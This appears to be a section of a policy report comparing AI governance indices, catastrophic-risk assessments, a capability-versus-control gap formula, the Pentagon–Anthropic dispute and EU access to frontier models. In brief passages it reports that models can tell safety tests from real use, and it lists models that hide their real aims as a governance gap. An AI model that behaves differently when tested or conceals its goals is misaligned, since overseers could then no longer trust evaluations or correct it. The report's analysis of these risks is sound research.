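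Other index makers show no clear pattern in how they rank their home countries. The British firm Oxford Insights ranked the United Kingdom second for readiness. The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by a South African team, ranked South Africa 77th, and the American Center for AI and Digital Policy left the United States out of its leading group.

The index teams' values influence the rankings more clearly than their nationalities do. China does well on the indicators chosen by a team that sees public confidence in AI as a sign of success, and badly on those chosen by a team that sees democracy as a condition of responsible AI. Each choice is debatable, but each team published its method, so readers can see the assumptions behind its ranking.

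Indices also reuse one another's data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that their rankings are right. Li and Yin, for example, use Oxford Insights' figures in their measure of policy and governance.

### What do counts of laws measure?

A count of laws depends on what the counter includes, even though it looks more objective than a survey of public trust. In 2025, Li and Yin gave the United States 8.9 points out of 10 for policy and governance and China 5.3, partly because American federal and state action on AI legislation had grown quickly. AGILE lowered the American score the same year because federal policy had become more lenient. Both descriptions were accurate, since federal policy moved towards deregulation while the states passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A count of all American laws can therefore rise while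 the federal government removes its own rules.

A yes-or-no indicator leaves out even more. AGILE gave South Korea half marks in 2025 because its AI Basic Act had passed but was not yet in force. Under the same rule, South Korea and Japan would now both get 100, since a law counts whether it governs AI or promotes its development. The score would not reflect that only South Korea's law allows the government to fine companies.

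One law can also count many times. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases since their first edition in which a country gained enforceable rules on a topic. The EU's AI Act accounted for 51 of these cases because the researchers counted it separately for each member state and topic, so the total is far higher than the number of new laws.

Counting individual duties is more useful, as Schwab and colleagues did for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions. They looked at risk assessment, model evaluation, bans and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, which suggests broad agreement, but only the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. A count of policy documents would miss this difference and show all twenty governments as active on AI.

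### Scoring policies without ranking countries

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) argues that an index like AGILE is valuable for revealing gaps, not for ranking countries. The evaluation framework that Prabhakar and colleagues published in August 2026 takes this idea further. Its 25 criteria assess whether a government's policies address serious risks, cover AI from development to use, protect the people affected, and give institutions the means to carry them out. A separate part covers public benefit and responsible innovation, so that a generous research budget cannot hide a lack of safety rules.

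The framework scores legal force and detail separately, which reveals differences that an average would hide. For example, a voluntary guide might score 5 out of 5 for detail and 1 for legal force, while a moderately detailed law with weak penalties might score 3 for both. Each would average 3, but the first government needs a law, while the second needs better rules and stronger penalties.

Prabhakar and colleagues' framework also treats missing evidence more cautiously than AGILE does, marking the gap "not scorable." When AGILE lacks a figure, it estimates one, either by applying the average growth across all countries to the previous year's value or by using the country's scores on related indicators. AGILE's table is therefore complete, but some of its entries are guesses.

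Leaving criteria unscored makes averages harder to compare. If an evaluator could score 24 criteria for the EU but only 17 for China, the two averages would cover different criteria, and China's might look better or worse because the hardest ones were missing. The evaluator would have to compare the two on the criteria scored for both, or report each criterion separately.

Prabhakar and colleagues describe the policies of all five economies, along with those of Britain, India and Singapore, but have not yet produced full country scores. Nobody can yet say how the five would compare on the 25 criteria or how closely two evaluators would agree. Even complete scores would not show whether a government could examine a frontier model, and none of the general indices measures this. AGILE comes closest because it gives credit for attending the first meeting of the international network of AI safety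 institutes, but a government could attend without having tested any models.

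## Do assessments of catastrophic risk show governance lagging behind capability?

Most of the indices above treat AI as an ordinary subject of public policy. A smaller group of assessments starts from civilisational risk, the risk of harm that could end or permanently damage human civilisation. These assessments generally conclude that governments are badly prepared. They provide good evidence that particular safeguards are missing, but none has measured the gap between AI capability and governance or shown how fast it is growing.

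### The argument for a widening gap

Governance can improve and still lag further behind capability. If officials, developers and testers get better at controlling AI every year, but AI systems gain dangerous abilities faster, the range of harmful things a system could do before anyone stopped it will grow. This can happen even while every agency truthfully reports progress.

Such a lag may matter more for AI than it did for earlier technologies. Aviation and medicine became safer partly because regulators learned from crashes and side effects. Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture*, an article on a July 2026 report by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, asks whether some AI failures would be too severe to allow a second chance. Regulators who respond only after accidents can still make aircraft safer, but that approach might be useless against an engineered pandemic.

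Growing capability can also weaken control directly. Models have learned to tell safety tests from real use, according to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A test that worked on last year's model may therefore reveal less about this year's, even if the testers are just as skilled. Concern about governance also extends to China, where a November 2025 review from Tsinghua University concluded that the gap between AI development and governance was widening.

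Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the idea as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential things AI systems can do at time t. C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments, other institutions and technical safeguards to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The formula covers prevention but not recovery after a catastrophe. The gap G(t) widens whenever capability grows faster than control. If capability rises from 50 to 100 on some scale while control rises from 40 to 60, the gap grows from 10 to 40 even though control has improved by half.

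Those numbers are invented, because neither quantity has an agreed measure. Sienicki and Sienicki call the formula conceptual shorthand and warn that it gives neither a safety threshold nor a probability of catastrophe. A widening gap may still leave an adequate margin for years if control starts far ahead of capability, while a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous.

Measuring the gap as a difference rather than a ratio also affects the answer. Suppose capability rises from 100 to 150 and control from 80 to 125. The difference grows from 20 to 25, but control rises from 80% to 83% of capability. Danger has risen if it depends on the difference and fallen if it depends on the ratio, and nobody has established which it depends on.

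Weak governance is also only one part of an argument that AI could end civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose any real influence over the future. An argument that AI could cause extinction through a disaster has to explain how a failure would start, spread, escape intervention and defeat every attempt at survival or recovery. A missing law makes some of those steps more likely but does not establish the rest. Laws can also use "catastrophic risk" to mean something much smaller, as California's SB 53 does, so a state could prepare well for that and have no plan for anything worse.

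### How a country can score 76 with no plan

The *Global Index for AI Safety* comes closest of any index to scoring countries on civilisational risk. Zeng, Lu and colleagues, from the Beijing team behind AGILE, released it on 7 February 2025 and have apparently not updated it since. It covers 40 countries but does not score the EU as a whole.

| Country | Score out of 100 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.0 | 1st |
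| China | 72.7 | 3rd |
| South Korea | 70.3 | 4th |
| Japan | 66.6 | 5th |
| France | 54.5 | 8th |
| Germany | 49.4 | 9th |
| Belgium (lowest EU member covered) | 17.1 | 39th |

The score has six pillars. Five cover a country's cybersecurity and recorded AI incidents, AI safety institutes, laws and technical frameworks, safety research, and participation in international safety efforts. The sixth, "existential safety preemption", covers planning to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival, with government action weighted at 60% and company action at 40%. Zeng and colleagues found no government strategy for existential risk in any of the 40 countries, so every country scored zero on the government portion. For the company portion, they used grades from the Future of Life Institute, which in 2024 ranged from D+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu.

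Zeng and colleagues do not state the pillars' weights. AGILE weights its pillars equally. If this index does too, each pillar is worth 16.7 points, and the government's part of the sixth pillar is worth 10. The table shows how the United States could have received its score, assuming for illustration that American companies earned a quarter of the points available to them.

| Part of the index | Share of total | Score | Points added |
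|---|---|---|---|
| The other five pillars, on average | 83.3% | 89.2 | 74.3 |
| Existential safety: government | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety: companies | 6.7% | 25 | 1.7 |
| Total | 100% | | 76.0 |

A country can therefore rank first in "AI safety readiness" without any plan for the worst outcome. If the overall score were instead the lowest pillar score, which might suit a risk that nobody can recover from, the United States would get 10 in this example. All 40 governments lose the same 10 points, so the most alarming finding in the index does not affect the ranking.

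International participation, by contrast, would be worth 16.7 points, so a country can earn more points by signing statements about AI safety than by having a strategy to prevent extinction. Zeng and colleagues measured participation by involvement in ten declarations, meetings and pledges, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The United States, counting its companies and academics, took part in all ten, China and South Korea in seven each, and Japan in six.

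The pillar on laws is weaker still. For the United States, the *Global Index for AI Safety* lists a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats. For China, Japan and South Korea, it lists general cybersecurity laws or bills. It lists no law for France, although the EU's AI Act had been in force there for six months. It also omits South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly had passed in December 2024.

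The scores are also old. Zeng and colleagues published them 18 days after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and before the EU's duties for models with systemic risk began to apply. The EU's Code of Practice now asks the developers that sign it to assess the risk of losing human control. This is not a government strategy, but the EU might get some credit for it in a new edition, depending on what counts as a strategy.

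### What have 24 countries prepared?

The World Internet Conference study that Qiao and colleagues published in November 2026 is more careful. It examines the governance readiness of 24 countries for frontier AI, meaning their publicly verifiable arrangements for dealing with its risks, as of 31 August 2026. The countries include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany and Italy. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a legal duty to report AI incidents, and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators. The study avoids the main fault of the 2025 index by not counting general cybersecurity and data protection laws as AI rules.

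The indicators cover six dimensions: institutions; technical safety and evaluation; verification and compliance; monitoring and emergency response; accountability; and international coordination. Institutions are the most developed. About two thirds of the countries have "relatively stable arrangements" (tier S or A) for setting standards. Technical evaluation, verification and accountability are weaker, and only about a quarter of the countries have such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

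Qiao and colleagues link five of the indicators to catastrophic and existential risks:

| Ability | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and continuing review | Over 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Under 30% |
| Controls on deployment, such as approval, suspension and withdrawal | About a fifth |

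The rarest of these abilities is keeping a dangerous model off the market or removing it. This gap is stronger evidence of a problem than a low overall score would be, because it identifies a capacity a government could build.

Qiao and colleagues publish no overall country scores, and they state that the sample is not a judgement or ranking of any country's governance capacity. The tiers below are therefore inferences, based on comparing the study's criteria with what the five economies have done. To reach tier S for laws, a country needs AI rules that apply across industries, binding duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy, an ethics code, and a penalty or similar decision about a specific AI product. Tier A requires only one kind of AI rule, plus a decision, investigation or regulatory meeting about a specific product.

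| Country | Likely tier for laws | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | S | Binding rules on generative AI and labelling; products removed |
| South Korea | S | AI Basic Act; privacy findings against DeepSeek |
| Italy | S | AI Act; fine on the maker of Replika |
| France, Germany | S or A | AI Act; depends on recent decisions about AI products |
| United States | A | State laws; FTC orders |
| Japan | A | AI Promotion Act; request to X about Grok |

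The United States and Japan would both count as having relatively stable arrangements, although no federal statute requires American developers to test their most capable models and Japan's AI law contains no penalties. The criteria list a "promotion act" without legal obligations among the qualifying kinds of rule.

Zeng Yi worked on all three assessments, leading the 2025 index, co-leading the 24-country study, and sitting on the seven-member panel that graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The assessments agree that preparation for extreme risks is poor. Zeng's colleagues on the panel and the study's other leaders, from Renmin University and Cambridge, may well have reached that view on their own, but the agreement should not count as three independent findings.

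### Scoring 21 governance documents

Another way to look for a gap is to check which risks governance documents cover. In early 2026 one analyst scored 21 prominent documents, including the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety policies of leading AI companies, against 29 kinds of risk. A document received 0 for omitting a risk, 1 for only mentioning it, 2 for including specific measures and 3 for backing those measures with enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64.

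The low average is weak evidence that governance is lagging. People's protection depends on the strongest rule that applies to them, but the average falls whenever a document concentrates on one subject. Suppose there are three risks and three laws, and each law deals fully with a different risk and ignores the other two. Every risk has an enforceable rule, yet the nine scores average only 1 out of 3. If exactly one of the 21 documents had fully covered each of the 29 risks, the average would have been 0.14, much lower than the actual figure.

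The sample also mixes binding laws, declarations and company policies from several countries, so the result doesn't describe any particular government. Anthropic's voluntary policy averaged 2.3 on keeping AI systems under human control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. These scores may fairly compare how much technical detail the two contain, but Anthropic can rewrite its policy at any time, while a company that breaks the AI Act risks a fine.

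The analyst's finding that 11 of the 29 risks had almost no coverage in any document is more informative, because one good rule in any of the documents would have been enough to take a risk off that list. The 11 included models that hide their real aims and emergencies that need several governments to act together. The lack of coverage for such emergencies is consistent with what Qiao and colleagues found about cross-border exercises. However, both of the analyst's findings depend on which documents were selected, and a second coder needs to check the scores because only one person assigned them.

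### Does any index measure both sides?

An index would need to score capability and governance on comparable scales to measure the gap between them. No published index does this in a way that could test whether governance lags behind capability, though several come close.

AGILE scores AI development and governance separately, but it measures each country against the average across countries. If AI became twice as capable in every country while governance stayed the same, the development scores would not change. Such an index can show that Ireland lags behind France, but not that governance worldwide lags behind the technology.

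Other assessments measure only capability or governance, or treat the two separately. Epinova Research's *Assessing AI Capabilities Across Six Major Countries and Economic Blocs* covers all five economies and Russia, but the components it lists, which include computing power, frontier models, chips and military use, measure capability rather than governance. FSDC's *Global AI Competitiveness Index Part 4*, a Hong Kong publication, is a separate volume on governance. It puts the EU ahead on rules and the United States and China ahead on the scale of implementation.

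The nearest proposal is an "Alignment Preparedness Index", which a sociologist suggests in *My global AI dataset from AI impacts to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The index would compare changes in a country's computing power with changes in its laws on AI safety. The post describes this as an early idea and gives no scores. Completing the index would require deciding how much legal change matches a given increase in computing power.

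### Does the evidence support the argument?

Capability and control have no common unit, which is a serious problem when both are rising. If a model's score on a hacking test doubles while the number of governments with AI safety institutes also doubles, nobody can say which grew more in any sense that matters for safety. But if capability rises while control stands still or falls, the gap widens on any reasonable scale, so no common unit is needed.

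Some evidence fits that simpler case, because two safeguards weakened as capability grew. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The American government has had no general power to demand safety test results since January 2025.

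Other safeguards became stronger. The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine model providers, California began to enforce safety frameworks, and American testers gained access to more companies' models. Capability can also help control, since a software maker can use a model like Mythos to find and repair flaws in its own products. There is no common unit for measuring control and capability, so these changes don't establish which has grown faster overall.

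A second weakness is that most of the scores are based on documents. Levy Yeyati (2025) argues that AI readiness indices reward formal strategies and patents but overlook governments' ability to adapt. Schwab and colleagues' findings illustrate the problem with rewarding formal strategies. Japan and the EU both have provisions in all four areas the study examined, but the EU's are binding in every area and Japan's in none. More broadly, the Global Center on AI Governance found that 42% of framework cases in the Global North and 78% in the Global South were not binding.

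Documents can also make a government look weaker than it is. The Future of Life Institute reports that within days of Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security. The department used an export-control directive, and later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol. American AI laws contained no power to suspend a frontier model, so a count of AI safety rules would have missed the government's ability to do so. Officials can evidently act quickly when they are alarmed enough, though a company can challenge an improvised use of an old law more easily than a power Congress has plainly granted.

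Defenders of the argument can reply that documents are still useful evidence of what is missing. A government with no procedure for reporting AI incidents will probably learn of them late, however talented its officials are. This reply is fair for reporting, testing and cross-border exercises, which need preparation, but less convincing for a shutdown, which a determined government may be able to arrange under other laws.

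The argument is also about rates of change, but most of the assessments cover a single point in time. The 2025 index has had one edition, the 24-country study is the first in a planned annual series, and the 21 documents were scored once. Incident counts do cover several years. Zeng and colleagues report that an OECD database recorded 366 incidents in 2022 and 7,979 in 2024, about 22 times as many. But the database collects media reports, and Qiao and colleagues warn that growth in the records is not the same as growth in actual incidents. After ChatGPT was released, journalists wrote far more about AI and many more people used it.

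The company grades are the closest to a time series. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic received a D+ for its existential safety strategy and OpenAI a D-. By July 2026 both had a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind still had a D, and xAI, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had an F. On this evidence, preparation by the leading companies barely improved while their models became much more capable. The comparison is imperfect because the later grade covers four indicators, including monitoring and research as well as strategy. The experts may also expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous, so a company could improve considerably and keep the same grade. That would be reasonable, because safety depends on whether precautions are adequate for the current models.

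Sceptics also object that all the incidents so far have been recoverable, and that poor preparation for an extreme event is not evidence of how likely the event is. Qiao and colleagues themselves describe the evidence on catastrophic risks as coming mainly from capability tests and expert opinion, with limited real-world exposure. Those who fear the gap reply that a record of recoverable accidents is what one would expect before an unrecoverable one. Both points are right, so the incident record cannot settle how likely a catastrophe is. The case for preparing depends on the size of the possible loss and the cost of preparing, and an incident-reporting system or a joint exercise costs very little compared with a pandemic or a ban on frontier AI.

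Researchers could measure parts of the gap by using the same unit for capability and control. For cyber attacks, they could compare how long an AI system needs to break into a network with how long people need to detect the attack, find its source and stop it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its models as the source twelve days after the hacking began. If attacks become faster and that delay does not shrink, the gap is widening, and an index of laws would not show it. Similar measures would be harder to design for biological weapons, because nobody can safely run the whole test, and hardest for permanent disempowerment, which might happen gradually, with no attack to time.

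## Is weak governance a lack of capacity or a political choice?

Governments may govern frontier AI lightly because they can't control it or because they don't want to, and the remedy depends on the reason. An agency that lacks experts needs money, but more money would do little for one whose political leaders don't want it to act. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE that Amazon and Microsoft supported, counts state control as real only where a government has both the ability and the will. In the cases below, the EU mostly lacked the ability, while the United States and China had more power than they chose to use for safety.

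### Four explanations

Some analysts attribute weak governance to a lack of expertise and money. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that regulators can't hire enough technical staff to match the industry's and lack the computing power to test frontier models, so they rely on what developers tell them. The paper cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. By comparison, the American testing centre has a yearly budget of $10 million.

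Others fear losing a technological race. On this view, whoever first builds AI far more capable than people could gain military and economic advantages that no rival could match. If a country restrained its own developers, that would then only change who builds the dangerous system. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*.

A third group doesn't regard light regulation as a failure, because it thinks early rules would do more harm than the risks. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". People who hold this view argue that lawmakers can't yet tell which dangers will prove serious, that bad rules are hard to repeal, and that compliance costs protect large companies from small competitors.

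Critics of the industry say companies have too much influence. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. They add that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully pressed for weaker duties on large models in the AI Act. The CERRE report adds that a state can monitor a few powerful companies more easily than many small ones, but that the powerful companies are also better able to capture the state.

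| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | An agency tightens control once it has staff and access | It has both and still doesn't act |
| Fear of losing a race | Limits follow when rivals accept similar ones | A government adopts limits although its rivals have not |
| Early rules do more harm | Policy tightens when new evidence of danger appears | Clear evidence changes nothing |
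| Company influence | Drafts weaken in the ways companies asked for | A government acts against large companies' wishes |

A single decision can have more than one explanation. American officials took frontier risks more seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos, which suggests that some of them had sincerely thought the danger was small. But officials also shortened the early access planned in the June order after companies complained.

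### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

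On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

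In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, and it had since backed away from most of it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also saw the threats as contradictory, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

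A month later, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In their view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

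The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires hostile intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority considered only what Anthropic does, while Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the law to deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, an industry group, had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

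The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government decides how its armed forces operate, and that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system creates uncertainty during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case and criticises Lin for giving that uncertainty too little weight. But the department could have solved much of the problem by buying from another supplier. Nobody disputed that it was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. The designation went further and kept Claude out of contractors' work for the department.

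The dispute shows how quickly the American government can act against a developer when it wants to, even under laws that do not mention AI. A year after Trump ended the safety reports that Biden had required under the Defense Production Act, Hegseth threatened to use the same law to remove restrictions set by a developer. The lack of a federal testing duty is therefore at least partly a choice. The case is weak evidence about expertise, because dropping a supplier takes far less skill than testing a model. It also counts against the simplest version of the argument that company influence explains weak governance, although Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns.

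### What China left out and the EU could not get

In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the CAC, acting alone, published the first draft of its generative AI measures. The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Six other agencies, including the economic planners, joined the CAC in issuing the final version that July, which omitted both provisions and promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision.

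Chinese authorities have also done less about catastrophic risk than they could. Existing law lets them require chatbots to pass a test for weapons-related risks before developers file them with regulators, but they have not done so.

The government's wish for growth and its rivalry with the United States are more likely reasons for this restraint than fear of large companies. Chinese regulators have acted against such companies. In November 2020 they halted what would have been the world's largest share offering, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan over its handling of data. Lack of expertise may also play a part, since a provincial office that can assess an AI model's political answers may have nobody qualified to assess its advice about pathogens.

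In the EU, by contrast, officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 because it might find weaknesses in systems they had to protect, but the European Commission could not yet compel access. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In the meantime, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model. A source told Bloomberg that any access to Mythos would probably also need the American government's approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

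At the start of June, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, test Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The Commission confirmed on 1 July that ENISA still had no access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call*, by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, described the suspension as a "kill switch" that another country had used.

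The Commission's new powers only partly solve this problem. It can fine Anthropic for refusing access, but a fine achieves little if American law forbids the company to comply. The EU also has few specialists to evaluate models and lacks information. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

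Even in the EU, some of the weakness was a choice. Its lawmakers had decided not to give the Commission these powers until August 2026. During the dispute over Mythos, the AI Office had also not used its existing power to designate models as posing systemic risk, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Choice explains more of the weakness in Japan, which deliberately wrote an AI law without penalties.

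### Could governments agree on binding limits?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international coordination is "close to impossible" for now, and that better summits would not change this. The United States can regulate its own companies at any time, so it would gain little from a treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Without inspections, neither country could trust the other to keep its promises. Countries with smaller AI industries depend on American or Chinese technology and hesitate to adopt strict rules for fear of losing access to it.

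They expect that only a serious crisis could break this deadlock, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety in 1986. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree which uses of AI are unacceptable and set up emergency channels between officials. Otherwise, a crisis would produce hasty rules, or rules that only the best-prepared countries had shaped.

The opposing argument is that the powers already agree on the most serious risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies four dangers that recur in official documents around the world: cyber attacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Washington and Beijing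 would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The article proposes limited measures for only these four dangers, including tests before release, a common compute threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and incident reports within about 72 hours.

Most of the article's evidence is soft or unfinished law. The American order on early access is voluntary, the Chinese framework has no legal force, and the federal bill the article cites was only a draft. Governments lose nothing by agreeing that engineered pathogens are dangerous, but they could lose a great deal by letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, since Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas and the article does not argue for comprehensive regulation.

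They disagree mainly about whether governments will act before a disaster. The article says that the nuclear industry, among others, adopted prompt incident reporting without waiting for a treaty. But governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents only in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, which supports Chatham House's view. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, which supports the advice to prepare. Incident reporting is probably the easiest agreement to reach on AI too, because a government can report an accident without revealing a model's weights.

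### Can one country's rules work if others don't follow?

A country can protect its own job applicants from a biased hiring tool regardless of what other countries do. It is harder for one country to deal alone with a model that helps people attack computer networks, because the attacker may be anywhere. National rules on such a model are much more effective if companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them.

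The EU has had some influence on companies. Anthropic committed to the EU's Code of Practice, and Regnier said that the Code's duty to assess risks covers services that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). Developers usually build one model for many markets, so a safety measure adopted for the EU can also protect people in Japan.

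It is less clear how much the Code has changed what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, before the Code existed. All three later weakened or dropped pledges to pause, even though they had signed the Code. A company can also keep a product out of Europe and release it unchanged elsewhere. Meta did this in 2024 with Llama models that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable European regulation.

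Foreign lawmakers have copied the EU less than its supporters hoped. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become the world's standard, "has yet to materialize" in AI. Many countries that might have copied the EU have turned away from binding rules or sought closer ties with Washington or Beijing. South Korea borrowed the EU's extra duties for risky uses but set very small fines, and Colorado replaced its similar law before it took effect.

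The EU's privacy law spread further than its AI Act partly because the EU rewarded countries that adopted comparable protection. Companies can send Europeans' personal data freely to a country whose safeguards the Commission judges adequate. Japan added protections for European data before it gained this status in 2019, and South Korea made its privacy commission independent in 2020 and gained the status in 2021. The AI Act offers foreign governments no comparable reward. The EU has also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which gives those governments a reason to wait.

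### Does regulation slow innovation?

Some regulation reduces innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines French labour rules that apply once a company has 50 employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to file patents, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. The paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%, although the missing patents would mostly have been for minor improvements.

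*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's privacy law took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The study did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained, so it can't show whether the law did more good than harm.

Other rules redirect innovation. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, found that the EU's carbon market increased low-carbon patents among regulated companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents. Duties to test and secure AI models might similarly encourage safety research, but nobody has yet measured this.

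*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 by comparing the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around it. The study measured the effects of a sudden ban, which is very different from a rule requiring developers to test a product before release.

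These studies provide little evidence about rules for frontier developers. They compare thousands of companies, apps or people, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A small manufacturer may stay below 50 employees to avoid paperwork, but a laboratory spending billions of dollars is unlikely to limit its revenue to $500 million to avoid publishing a safety framework. Patents and apps are also poor measures of progress in this field because companies keep their best methods secret, and counting every new product as a success would include dangerous models.

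For frontier developers, delay probably matters more than the cost of paperwork. The leading Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones. If the United States required 30 days of testing before release and Chinese developers faced no delay, the American lead would shrink by between an eighth and a third. But the loss would not grow with each new model, because a company can start training the next model while officials test the previous one.
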